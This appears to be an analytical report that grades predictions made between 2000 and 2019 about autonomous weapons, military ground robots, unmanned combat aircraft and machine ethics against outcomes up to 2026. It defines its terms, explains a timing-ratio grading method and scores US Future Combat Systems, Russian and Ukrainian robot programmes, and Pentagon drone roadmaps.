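# Predictions about machine ethics and autonomous weapons from 2000 to 2019, and how they turned out

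## What is scored, and how a prediction is graded

Between 2000 and 2019, legislatures, armed forces, researchers and campaigners made dated predictions about weapons that choose their own targets and machines that reason about ethics. Some named a year by which a share of an army's vehicles would run without a crew. Others expected a treaty against autonomous weapons, or software that would apply moral rules to its own actions. By December 2026, most of the dates had passed, and most of the rest were close enough to judge. How often did the predictions hold, and were the misses early or late? The answers are also indirect evidence of how far to trust current forecasts about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, within ethical limits.

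People who disagree about whether "killer robots" have arrived often disagree about what the words cover, so the definitions come first.

### Autonomous weapons

The definition most often used in the international debate comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The 2012 definition, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes in full, had "a human operator" instead of "an operator". The new wording makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) also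 found that the new directive preserves the old definition.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do once someone switches it on, so a weapon with an autonomous mode counts even if its crew usually leaves that mode off. A weapon also counts if an operator watches it and can stop the attack; the directive's term for this is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still do a great deal: find and track possible targets, time the shot, or provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon through the last part of its flight. The boundary depends on what counts as a group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, and a model of tank is not. Consider a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area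 until it finds or receives a target and then dives into it. If an operator sends it against a column of tanks that he has picked out on a screen, it is semi-autonomous. If he sends it to circle over a valley and hit any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous. (The hardware can be identical in both cases, which makes it hard to tell from a wreck or a video which kind of attack took place.)

Taken literally, the definition also covers older weapons, such as ship-defence guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, which were in service well before 2000. Nobody who predicted autonomous weapons in 2007 meant those, so a kind of system already in service when a prediction was made cannot fulfil it. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

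The main requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the directive.

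The definition may soon change. On June 5, 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid rewrite. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the new text to cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Decision-support systems, which are software that proposes targets to people who then order the attack, don't currently count as autonomous weapons. They wouldn't under Bondar and Mande's definition either, as long as people kept giving the orders. The terms are unclear even in their paper. They write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" (a drone that does everything on board, without a link to an operator) and later that Russia "is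 already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which can both be true only if the two phrases mean different things.

The 2012 and 2023 wording is the right one to keep for grading old predictions, because a definition adopted in 2026 cannot change what a speaker meant in 2007.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many speakers preferred different terms, which sort weapons by what the person does. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three categories, and Human Rights Watch (2013) matched two of them, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop, to the directive's terms.

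| Position of the person | What happens in an attack | Nearest term in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon attacks only when a person orders it | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | The weapon selects and attacks; a person watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | The weapon selects and attacks; no person takes part | Autonomous, without supervision |

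The two definitions match closely but not exactly. Campaigners often wrote of "fully autonomous weapons", and Human Rights Watch used that phrase for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the person makes no practical difference. A weapon whose operator has a second or two to veto an attack formally counts as supervised under the directive, but might well count as fully autonomous under the campaigners' definition. Neither body was neutral, since the Defense Department buys weapons and Human Rights Watch wanted a ban and made its own forecast of when the weapons would arrive. Still, both classify weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

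### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the research field that tries to make machines themselves act on ethical principles, as distinct from the ethics of the people who build and use them. A typical small case from the 2000s was a program that reminded a patient to take a medicine and had to decide when to stop reminding and tell a doctor. Some researchers wrote principles into such programs as rules, and others trained programs on examples of human judgements. The field is relevant to autonomous weapons because the laws of war allow attacks only on combatants and military objects (distinction) and forbid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians (proportionality). To choose its own targets lawfully, a weapon would have to apply both rules, or people would have to confine it to places where it could not break them. Predictions about machine ethics are harder to grade than predictions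 about vehicles because "a machine that reasons about ethics" could mean one whose answers most people accept, or one that applies a principle consistently and acts on it, and a machine can fit either description without fitting the other.

### Forecasts, targets and warnings

A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, while a target is what the speaker wants achieved by a date. A legislature can set a target to push a reluctant army along without believing the army will meet it, so a missed target is evidence about plans and budgets but only weak evidence about anyone's foresight.

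Warnings are hard to grade because a warning is a prediction of what will happen unless somebody acts, so the grader has to check whether anybody did. If nobody acted and the event didn't happen, the warning was wrong. If governments acted and the event didn't happen, the action may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary, and there is usually no way to tell which. If the event happened within the predicted time, the prediction was right, regardless of what people had done to prevent it.

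Grading every statement as a plain forecast, without these conditions, would lose too much of what campaigners and legislatures meant, because the condition was often their reason for speaking. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did grade this way, using 81 statements from the 1990s about the year 2020. Where an author had written that a technology might be available if research went well, they graded the claim that it would be available, because they needed uniform statements for their statistics.

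### How far a thing must have come

The prediction "Armies will have robot tanks" could mean a prototype on a test range or a regiment of them, so this report distinguishes three thresholds. A system is demonstrated when it has done the stated task in a test or exercise. It is fielded when a force has it available for operational use; the Department of Defense's definition of fielding likewise excludes testing, exercises and experiments. It is in routine use when forces use it as an ordinary part of operations. For an ethics program, the equivalent thresholds would be a laboratory result, a product that includes the program, and ordinary reliance on it. For a treaty, they would be the opening of negotiations, an agreed text and entry into force.

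Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, chose a threshold near the low end. They counted a technology as having arrived once someone in any technologically developed country had built a system and either qualified it through tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operational use, even as an experiment. They did this because they wanted to measure technology apart from politics, and armies often wait for a war before fielding what they can already build. That suits their question, but a senator who says that a third of the army's vehicles will be robots is making a claim about politics and money as well as engineering, and a prototype does not make the claim true. So the threshold has to come from the speaker's own words. Any country can meet it unless the speaker named one, in which case only that country counts.

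### The timing ratio

The horizon of a prediction, h, is the number of years between the statement and the date it names. If the event actually took a years from the statement, the timing ratio is

r = a / h

A ratio of 1 means that the event happened in the predicted year. A ratio above 1 means it happened later than predicted, and a ratio below 1 means it happened earlier. Dividing by the horizon puts short and long predictions on one scale. For example, an event that happens five years late gives r = 2 if it was predicted five years ahead, and r = 1.2 if it was predicted 25 years ahead.

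If the event has not happened, a is unknown but cannot be less than the time already elapsed, so for a statement made in year s

r ≥ (2026 − s) / h

Even if the event never comes, the lower bound for a 2017 statement about 2025 can be only r ≥ 1.1 by now, while a 2000 statement about 2010 can already have r ≥ 2.6. The first bound is smaller because the statement is newer, so it is no sign of better judgement. Averaging such bounds as if they were final ratios will make forecasters look more accurate than they were. Very short horizons make the ratio sensitive to small delays. With h = 2, a one-year delay changes it by 0.5.

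The wording of the deadline decides what the ratio has to satisfy.

A prediction that an event will happen "by 2015" passes if the event happens before the end of 2015. Any r up to 1 therefore passes, even if the event happened long before then.

A prediction of "around 2015" names a point in time, so the event can come too early as well as too late. Grading it requires some tolerance, and a usable one comes from a study by Fye and colleagues that Kott and Perconti review. The study accepted an event within 30 percent of the horizon on either side of the named year, so the ratio r can range from 0.7 to 1.3. For a prediction made in 2005, "around 2015" covers 2012 to 2018.

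"A third by 2015" specifies a quantity as well as a date, so the arrival of the first machine isn't enough to fulfil the prediction. An army with 3,000 vehicles would need 1,000 of them to be robots. The grader has to find the share reached in 2015 and the year, if any, in which the share reached a third, which is the year used in the ratio. The grader also has to define which vehicles the total includes, because a third of the vehicles bought in 2015 is a much smaller number than a third of all vehicles in service.

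### The grades

Each prediction gets one of six grades.

- Met: the event reached the threshold within the time that the wording allows.
- Date too early: the event came after the deadline, or the deadline has passed and work towards the event continues.
- Date too late: the event came before the wording allowed, as when a speaker says "not before 2040" and it happens in 2025.
- Wrong in kind: developments took a different form, and a later date would not rescue the prediction. Somebody who expected humanoid infantry and got cheap flying drones belongs here.
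- Open: the deadline lies after December 2026 and the event has not happened.
- Cannot be scored: the statement has no usable date or threshold, or the evidence is missing.

The second grade, "date too early", is lenient because it implies that the event will eventually happen, and an event that is eleven years overdue may never happen. The ratio offsets this a little, since "at least 2.1" looks much worse than 1.2.

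An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. In 2005 someone predicts that a system will be fielded by 2015, so h = 10. Engineers demonstrate it in 2012, an army fields it in 2022, and it is still not in routine use by 2026.

| Threshold | Year reached | Years taken | Timing ratio | Grade at this threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 2012 | 7 | 0.7 | Met |
| Fielded | 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | Date too early |
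| Routine use | Not by 2026 | At least 21 | At least 2.1 | Date too early |

The speaker said "fielded", so the grade is "date too early" and the ratio is 1.7. An admirer could accurately cite the 2012 demonstration and say the prediction came true three years early, while a critic could just as accurately say that it still has not come true in 2026. The only way to prevent this is to set the threshold from the original wording before looking at the outcome, and to give both grades where the wording reasonably supports two readings.

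### Limits of the method

The predictions are a collection of well-known statements, not a random sample. People remember predictions that were bold or that turned out badly or uncannily well, and they forget the cautious ones. The share of predictions that were met therefore does not measure the success rate of experts in general. Kott and Perconti reduced this problem by searching for everything published between 1990 and 2000 that made specific claims about 2020, but they still ended up with only five sets of publications.

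Many of the statements also come from a few institutions, especially in the United States. When a defence department repeats a date in successive plans, or campaigners quote one another's estimates, ten statements may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones.

Hindsight is harder to deal with. People who know what happened tend to interpret a vague prediction in light of the outcome, generously or harshly depending on who made it. The ten experts who graded forecasts for Kott and Perconti all assumed that a forecast referred to a system rather than a single component, but they often had to guess which features or functions the forecaster meant, and different experts may have guessed differently. Setting the threshold before grading only partly solves the problem, because whoever sets it in 2026 already knows what happened.

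## Robot ground vehicles: the American and Russian targets

### What Congress asked for in section 220

In October 2000, Section 220 of the US Congress's *Public Law 106–398* set the armed forces the goal of fielding enough unmanned technology that a third of their deep-strike aircraft would have no crew by 2010 and that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". No unmanned aircraft had joined the deep-strike fleet by 2010. The ground target was also missed, though how it was missed depends on two definitions that later accounts tend to leave out.

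Congress counted a vehicle as unmanned if it was "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled" and if its users could recover and reuse it. A tank that a soldier drove by radio would have qualified, so the target was not a prediction of autonomous weapons. The target was for a third of "operational ground combat vehicles", which meant only those that the army bought through one programme, Future Combat Systems. That fleet did not exist yet, and the thousands of tanks and troop carriers already in service were not counted.

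Some later accounts left out the restriction. Weiner (2005) wrote in the New York Times article *A New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to the Battlefield* that Congress had "ordered" a third of the military's ground vehicles to become robotic within a decade, though Congress had only set a goal and had allowed fifteen years. A later commentary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the target as 30 percent of all army vehicles. The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) keeps the original meaning, restating the goal as a third of the combat vehicles in Future Combat Systems.

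Probably no one in Congress expected the army to hit the target. The idea came from Senator John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who had called for a third of all military vehicles to be robotic by 2015. *Senators Love Robots* (2006), a comment on Military.com, says, "Nobody expected it to happen, literally," and recalls a magazine's verdict from 2000 that Warner had "fired his shotgun into the heavens and gotten everybody's attention". But Congress backed section 220 with $100 million for demonstration programmes and required each service to submit an acquisition strategy with costs up to 2030.

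### Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was the army's attempt to rebuild itself around lighter vehicles that it could move to a war in days. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, announced the wider plan in October 1999. He wanted to deploy a brigade in four days and five divisions in thirty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. A family of manned and unmanned vehicles, linked by a single information network, would replace the heavy Abrams tank and the Bradley infantry carrier. The army hoped to have its first unit ready in 2011 and to convert the whole force by 2032. Section 220 set its target as a share of the programme's own vehicles, so the army could have met it by equipping only a few brigades.

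A typical unit would have had 2,245 soldiers and 151 robots, as Weiner reported, or about one robot for every fifteen soldiers. Most of the robots were not fighting machines. The Pentagon's test office described the plans for fiscal 2004 in *Future Combat Systems Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*:

- up to 1,215 backpack robots of about 30 pounds, at roughly $30,000 each, for scouting and bomb disposal
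- about 1,200 MULEs, carriers of 5,000 to 7,000 pounds, of which about 300 would have anti-tank missiles and a machine gun
- 675 Armed Robotic Vehicles of 10,000 to 20,000 pounds, some with a 30-millimetre gun and some with only surveillance equipment, at about $5 million each before weapons and sensors

The backpack robots were the easier target, and similar machines were already exploring caves and handling bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The large robots had trouble driving themselves. In army tests in 2002 and 2003, experimental vehicles crossed desert and snow, but a person had to intervene about every two kilometres, or every twenty minutes. By day they drove cross-country at a quarter of the speed of a manned vehicle. In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a 142-mile desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than eight miles.

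Meanwhile, the estimated cost of the whole programme rose from $91.4 billion when the army awarded the contract in 2003 to $163.7 billion by early 2007, according to Route Fifty's *GAO expresses doubts about FCS path* (2007). Independent cost analysts at the Pentagon expected it to cost between $203 billion and $234 billion.

*Defense Acquisitions* (Francis, 2009), testimony to a Senate subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, traced the trouble to the programme's start. In 2003 only 40 percent of its critical technologies were close to maturity, although Pentagon policy required all of them to be mature. The planned software grew from 33 million lines of code to more than 114 million, and the manned vehicles grew from 19 tons to 29, too heavy for the transport plane the army had designed them to fit. By 2009 the army had spent about 60 percent of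 its development money but had only reached the preliminary design.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling the manned vehicles on April 6, 2009. He thought their design ignored the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and he wanted more confidence in the plan before spending over $87 billion on them, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* report on the programme's key decisions. On June 23 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, cancelled the programme itself. The army tried to move the robots' navigation system to a new vehicle for dealing with roadside bombs, but dropped both in 2011.

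So the robots weren't the main reason the programme ended, and they had never received much of its money. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, ground robots accounted for $125.6 million of the programme's $2.98 billion budget request for 2010, about 4 percent. The Department of Defense roadmap, published two weeks after Gates's announcement, shows that the Pentagon planned to spend $210 million on buying ground robots of every kind from 2009 to 2013, against $8.9 billion for unmanned aircraft. At $5 million each, that would buy 42 Armed Robotic Vehicles. The Pentagon had not budgeted enough to meet the one-third target by 2015, whatever the engineers might have achieved.

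### What the engineers expected in 2002

The army had received a more sober assessment seven years earlier. It had asked the National Research Council, the study arm of the US National Academies, whether robot vehicles could be ready in time for Future Combat Systems. The council's study, *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), found that the army hadn't decided what it wanted the robots to do, so the study committee made up four example vehicles and estimated when the technology for each would be ready.

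| Example | Job | What the machine does for itself | Road speed required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Explore buildings and tunnels | Nothing; a person drives it from a distance | Not specified |
| Donkey | Carry supplies for a small unit | Follows a leader, or finds its own way to a chosen point | 40 km/h |
| Wingman | Scout or fire in support of troops | Carries out an assigned mission without further guidance | 100 km/h |
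| Hunter-Killer | Find and attack the enemy as a team of robots | As Wingman, and exchanges information and orders over a network | 120 km/h |

*Roadmaps to the Future*, the seventh chapter of the National Academies study, sets out a "most optimistic" schedule on which Hunter-Killer could join Future Combat Systems in 2025. The schedule assumed that engineers would close every technical gap on time, including the risky ones, and that the army would decide at the outset what it wanted from Hunter-Killer. It did not cover the engines, weapons and radio networks that the robots would need. An army task force had independently arrived at 2025 for robots of this class, and at 2009 for something like Donkey.

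The committee used a standard scale of technology readiness, on which a component reaches level 6 once engineers have demonstrated it in a relevant environment. For an army robot, that means a battlefield, with bad weather, smoke, unmapped ground, obstacles and an enemy who jams radio signals. The army had mostly tested its robots in good weather on known terrain, with the difficult obstacles removed. The committee therefore gave a much lower level, and a correspondingly later date, to robots that might have looked nearly finished after such tests. The desert race of 2004 soon gave some support to this caution, because the entrants failed within eight miles even without an enemy.

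The committee also thought that total autonomy was "unlikely to be achieved even in the far term", and advised the army not to aim for it. Even Hunter-Killer would work in a team with soldiers, who would keep a minimum of control. The committee gave no year for "the far term", so the prediction can't be scored, but no army had achieved total autonomy by December 2026.

### What the New York Times reported in 2005

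Weiner's article appeared on February 16, 2005, when Future Combat Systems was the largest military contract in American history, at $127 billion. According to the article, the Pentagon predicted that robots would be "a major fighting force in the American military in less than a decade". Gordon Johnson, who led robotics work at the Joint Forces Command, said, "By 2015, we think we can do many infantry missions." He compared a robot to an infantryman who acts by himself under certain controls, which he called "supervised autonomy".

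Charles Shoemaker, who ran the Army Research Laboratory's robotics office, made the narrower claim that convoys of robots should be able to find their way through deep woods or dense cities within ten years. Robert Finkelstein, the president of a robotics company, gave the latest date. He was telling the Pentagon that a robot that "looks, thinks and fights like a soldier" might take until 2035.

The article also predicted that within two months, by April, an armed version of a bomb-disposal robot would be in Baghdad, controlled by a soldier with a laptop. That December, Popular Science's *Robots Go to War* reported that the army had tested an armed version of the Talon, a bomb-disposal robot, but had not yet approved it for combat.

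Driving improved much faster. In October 2005, five vehicles finished DARPA's second desert race, on a course of about 131 miles, and one of the magazine's interviewees thought a version of the winner could join military convoys almost immediately. Scott Myers, whose company built experimental robots for the army, said the robots could do 60 percent of what human scouts did and would reach 90 percent by 2010. These percentages depend on which scouting tasks are counted, and he didn't specify them. The magazine was more cautious about armed robots, judging that a ground vehicle able to identify and attack enemies without a human command was "decades away".

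The difference seems to come from how specific the predictions were. Finkelstein and the National Research Council committee described a particular machine and asked what it would need, while Johnson's "many infantry missions" could mean almost anything from carrying water to storming a house. Self-interest is a weaker explanation, because Johnson and Myers both had robots to promote, but Finkelstein was in the business too.

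### What the American army got

By April 2009 the Department of Defense had sent more than 6,000 ground robots to Iraq and Afghanistan. They were useful, but hardly any could be called combat vehicles. They had been developed from the small remotely controlled machines that the army already had in 2000. The department also expected people to keep full control of the decision to fire "for a significant period into the future".

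As the 2015 deadline approached, the army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, admitted that the service would fall well short of the one-third target. In Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*, she called the target "pretty aggressive" and blamed cost and technical difficulty. Both were real obstacles, but Future Combat Systems, the program that was supposed to supply the vehicles, had already ended in 2009.

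Driverless convoys came closest to the predictions. In DARPA's 2007 contest, several vehicles drove themselves through urban traffic within the six-hour limit. In January 2014 the army's vehicle research centre and the contractor Lockheed Martin announced that they had run a convoy of driverless trucks through urban and rural test courses at Fort Hood, Texas. That met Shoemaker's ten-year forecast if a test course counts as a city. Many people reading his forecast would have pictured routine driverless convoys, which had not arrived by 2026.

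The army later tried again with the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed robot that soldiers would control from another vehicle. CSET reported that General James McConville, then chief of staff, told senators the army was "aggressively pursuing" such unmanned ground vehicles, linked to human-controlled systems. The army halted the programme in 2025 before any of the vehicles reached ordinary units.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

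The infantry robots forecast for the American army in 2005 eventually appeared in the Ukrainian army. Weiner (2005) reported that the Pentagon expected robots to haul munitions, gather intelligence and search buildings. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps (2025) reported that its ground robots were doing similar work: delivering ammunition and medical supplies, evacuating the wounded, clearing routes, carrying out reconnaissance, laying mines and firing on Russian troops.

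*In 2025, the military's request for ground robotic systems was fully met*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that deliveries for 2025 exceeded the armed forces' orders. Units obtained another 62 robots through DOT-Chain Defence, a digital platform that handles specific requests quickly. Deliveries may have exceeded orders because the orders were low, and the corps was publicising its own technology. Still, the army placed annual orders for robots and used them for supply runs and evacuations. By the thresholds used for grading, ground robots were in routine use for these jobs in Ukraine by 2025.

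Operators steer most of Ukraine's ground robots through a camera and a radio or cable link, and a person decides when to fire. Software has taken over more of the targeting on flying drones. Johnson was right about many of the jobs, but he expected robots to carry out a soldier's instructions by themselves, without a driver. Needing a driver may not matter much for a supply robot. The army wants the driver out of range of enemy fire, and a driver several kilometres away is out of range of most of it.

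### Russia's 30 percent

Russia is often said to have planned an army that would be 30 percent robotic by 2025. There was an official programme, which the defence ministry approved in 2014, according to Defaiya's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014), a repost of a Russian agency report. In February 2016 a Russian official said that the army would complete its robot programme by 2025 and that new systems were already in testing, according to Defaiya's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016). The same month Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov promised combat robots that could act independently on the battlefield. Viktor Murakhovsky, a military expert, was less impressed and linked any serious "leap forward" in robotics to artificial intelligence, in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016).

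The percentage has weaker support. Its best source is a blog post, The Dragon's Tales' *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (January 4, 2016). According to the post, a research and development programme approved by Russia's Military Industrial Committee aimed to have "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms" make up about 30 percent of Russian combat power in ten years. The figure was therefore a target for 2025, although some later retellings give 2030. It also covers machines that people steer, which fits Russian usage at the time. In 2015, according to *Russian Robotics*, an official of Russia's Advanced Research Foundation included remote-controlled platforms in his definition of robots. However, an English paraphrase on a blog is weak evidence of what a Russian committee decided, and "combat power" could refer to vehicles, firepower or damage to the enemy.

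Russia's best-known combat robot, the Uran-9, first went to war in Syria in 2018 and did badly. It is a tracked, remotely controlled vehicle with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. At a conference that year, a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute reported that operators had repeatedly lost contact with it, twice for as long as an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it only from a few hundred metres away instead of the planned several kilometres. The gun sometimes failed to fire, and the vehicle could not shoot accurately while moving. The National Research Council committee had warned in 2002 about this gap between performance on test grounds and on battlefields.

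Ground robots did not make up a third of the Russian army by any measure by 2025. That year Vasily Burenok (Буренок, 2025), in *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the battlefield"), was still proposing robots as a remedy for the weaknesses of Russia's ground weapons and listing the research problems to solve first. Russia was using so many flying drones that President Putin ordered a separate unmanned systems branch in the autumn of 2025, as the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* reports. These drones might have brought Russia to 30 percent if combat power means damage to the enemy, but the claim can't be settled without a definition of combat power.

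### Score cards

Section 220 is hard to grade because the army never fielded the combat vehicles of Future Combat Systems, so the robot share of them can't be calculated. The army did plan to salvage the programme's backpack robots for its infantry brigades, and if those had counted as combat vehicles, the share would have been 100 percent. Since the programme no longer exists, the target can't be met even at a later date, and its literal grade is "wrong in kind". Warner's original call for a third of all military vehicles to be robotic doesn't depend on the programme, so it is the better test of how fast robots arrived.

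The committee offered 2025 as the most optimistic date for the Hunter-Killer, so it is best read as "not before 2025", which has proved correct. A forecast that the robot would be ready in 2025 would have been wrong, though so far only by a little.

The United States was already flying armed drones when the article appeared, so those drones don't count as fulfilling the Pentagon's 2005 prediction of a robot fighting force.

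| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Congress, 2000: a third of Future Combat Systems combat vehicles unmanned | Target | By 2015 | Fielded | Programme cancelled in 2009 with no such fleet | Wrong in kind | None |
| Warner, 2000: a third of all military vehicles robotic (ground part) | Target | By 2015 | Fielded | Far below a third | Date too early | At least 1.7 |
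| National Research Council, 2002: Hunter-Killer | Forecast of the earliest date | Not before 2025 | Ready to field | Not fielded | Met; date too early if read as "by 2025" | At least 1.0 |
| Pentagon, in Weiner, 2005: robots a major fighting force | Forecast | Within 10 years | Routine use, United States | Not on the ground | Date too early | At least 2.1 |
| Johnson, 2005: many infantry missions under supervised autonomy | Forecast | By 2015 | Fielded, United States | Not reached; Ukraine uses mostly remote control | Date too early | At least 2.1 |
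| Shoemaker, 2005: robot convoys in woods or cities | Forecast | Within 10 years | Demonstrated | Test-course convoy in 2014 | Met; date too early if read as "fielded" | 0.9; at least 2.1 if fielded |
| Finkelstein, 2005: a robot that looks, thinks and fights like a soldier | Forecast | By 2035 | Demonstrated | Not reached | Open | None yet |
| Myers, 2005: robots at 90 percent of a scout's ability | Forecast | By 2010 | None given | No agreed measure | Cannot be scored | None |
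| Russian plan, in The Dragon's Tales, 2016: 30 percent of combat power | Target | By 2025 | Fielded, Russia | Few ground robots, many flying drones | Cannot be scored; date too early for ground vehicles alone | At least 1.1 for ground vehicles |

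## Unmanned combat aircraft and the official roadmaps

The law that set the 2015 goal for ground vehicles also called for a third of America's deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, to fly without crews by 2010. Two years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) made a more cautious forecast. It predicted that by 2012 the department would "probably be operating F-16-size UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles), drones as big as a standard American fighter. These would attack or jam enemy air defences, but would only "possibly" carry out deep strikes, even two years after Congress's deadline.

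### The 2002 roadmap

The roadmap also set goals with deadlines. The first was to develop an unmanned combat aircraft and assess it for operational use by fiscal year 2010. The air force had budgeted for up to 36 such aircraft by 2010 and expected the first 14 by 2008. The navy wanted a version that could fly from aircraft carriers. This version was due to enter service "before 2015" according to one chapter and in 2016 according to another.

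The goals were targets, but the statement about 2012 was a forecast, since it described what the department would "probably" operate. Two senior officials had sent out the document, whose full title is *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002), in March 2003 with a covering memo that described it as "directive in nature". The forecast was bold because only a 12,000-pound demonstrator, the X-45A, had flown, and engineers had just begun to design the X-45C, a stealthy version about as heavy as a loaded F-16.

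### Autonomous control levels

To judge how soon drones could do without pilots, the officials used a scale of ten "autonomous control levels" that dated from 2000:

1. A person guides the aircraft remotely.
2. The aircraft monitors its own condition.
3. It adapts to failures and flight conditions.
4. It replans its own route.
5. Several aircraft coordinate as a group.
6. The group replans its tactics.
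7. The group works towards tactical goals.
8. The group shares control among its members.
9. The group works towards strategic goals.
10. Swarms are fully autonomous.

A chart in the roadmap placed aircraft on this scale by year, ending in 2025. The remotely guided Pioneer of the 1980s was at the bottom, and the planned combat drones were much higher. Nobody had built the aircraft in the upper part of the chart, so its apparent record of steady progress was no evidence that the plans were realistic. The 2005 edition relabelled the planned combat drones on the chart as goals.

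The officials expected the progress to come from faster computers. They extrapolated from processor speeds, which doubled every 18 months, and predicted that commercial chips would reach a terahertz (1,000 gigahertz) between 2015 and 2020. A fast chip ran at about 3 gigahertz in 2002, so reaching a terahertz would take about 8.4 doublings, or 12.6 years. The officials then worked out what drones could do with the extra speed. Finding sea mines near a beach from live video would take about 1.8 terahertz, which they expected in 2016, when the navy's combat drone was due.

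The chips never got that fast. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot, and the fastest desktop processors of the mid-2020s reached about 6 gigahertz. The officials cited Moore's law, but it describes the number of transistors on a chip, and more transistors don't guarantee a faster clock. The officials also expected silicon to reach a physical limit between 2015 and 2020, when the parts of a transistor shrank to 0.1 micron, but manufacturers were selling chips with smaller features by 2004.

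Three years later the officials compared processors with the human brain. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030* (2005), they rated the brain at 100 trillion instructions per second and expected a processor of that speed to cost about $10,000 by 2030. This forecast came true early. By 2025 a graphics card that cost about $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, because it did thousands of them in parallel. (An instruction and an arithmetic operation aren't quite the same, but the forecast was rough anyway.)

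Cheap computing did not lead to the combat drones that officials had expected. They had imagined that a drone could get its equivalent of training at Top Gun, the navy's fighter school, through a "download in seconds". They did admit that nobody knew how much software a machine would need in order to think, which was a more serious gap than any uncertainty about chips.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the defense secretary, rejected the idea of levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of them. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the board's report, called the levels "counter-productive" because they made designers think too much about the computer and too little about how it would work with its operator. The levels also gave the false impression that autonomy comes in discrete steps and that engineers can build an aircraft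 to stay at one level for a whole mission. No single level describes a drone that can take off and fly to its patrol area by itself but needs a person for every decision about a target.

The board wanted designers to decide instead which tasks the person and the computer would each do, in each phase of a mission and at each level of command. Decisions like these are hard to forecast with a trend line because no single quantity is rising. A forecast based on technology alone would also miss the board's finding that the armed forces weren't fully using the autonomy they already had, such as automatic take-off and landing. Operators often didn't trust the machines, and commanders had rushed them to war without enough training.

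### How the dates moved

The 2005 roadmap repeated the goal of assessing a combat drone in almost the same words, but without the 2010 deadline. Other dates also changed.

| Event | Date in the 2002 roadmap | Date in the 2005 roadmap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat drone assessed for possible fielding | Fiscal 2010 | None | Programme cancelled in 2006 |
| First flight of the X-45C | Late 2005 | 2007 | Never flew |
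| First flight of a carrier-capable combat drone | Late fiscal 2006 | 2007 | X-47B flew in February 2011 |
| Carrier combat drone in service | Before 2015, or 2016 | 2015–2020 | Not in service |

The third row can be scored exactly. The date given in 2002 was four years away, but the flight took nine, a timing ratio of about 2.3. The date given in 2005 was two years away, but the flight took six, a ratio of 3. The newer estimate was proportionally worse because officials had postponed the flight by only a year.

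The 2005 document was also less prescriptive. Dyke Weatherington, deputy director of the Pentagon's drone planning task force, told reporters that it did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005). The magazine suggested that the forecasts might still be having an effect, with defence leaders cutting crewed fighter programmes because they expected equally powerful and cheaper drones soon.

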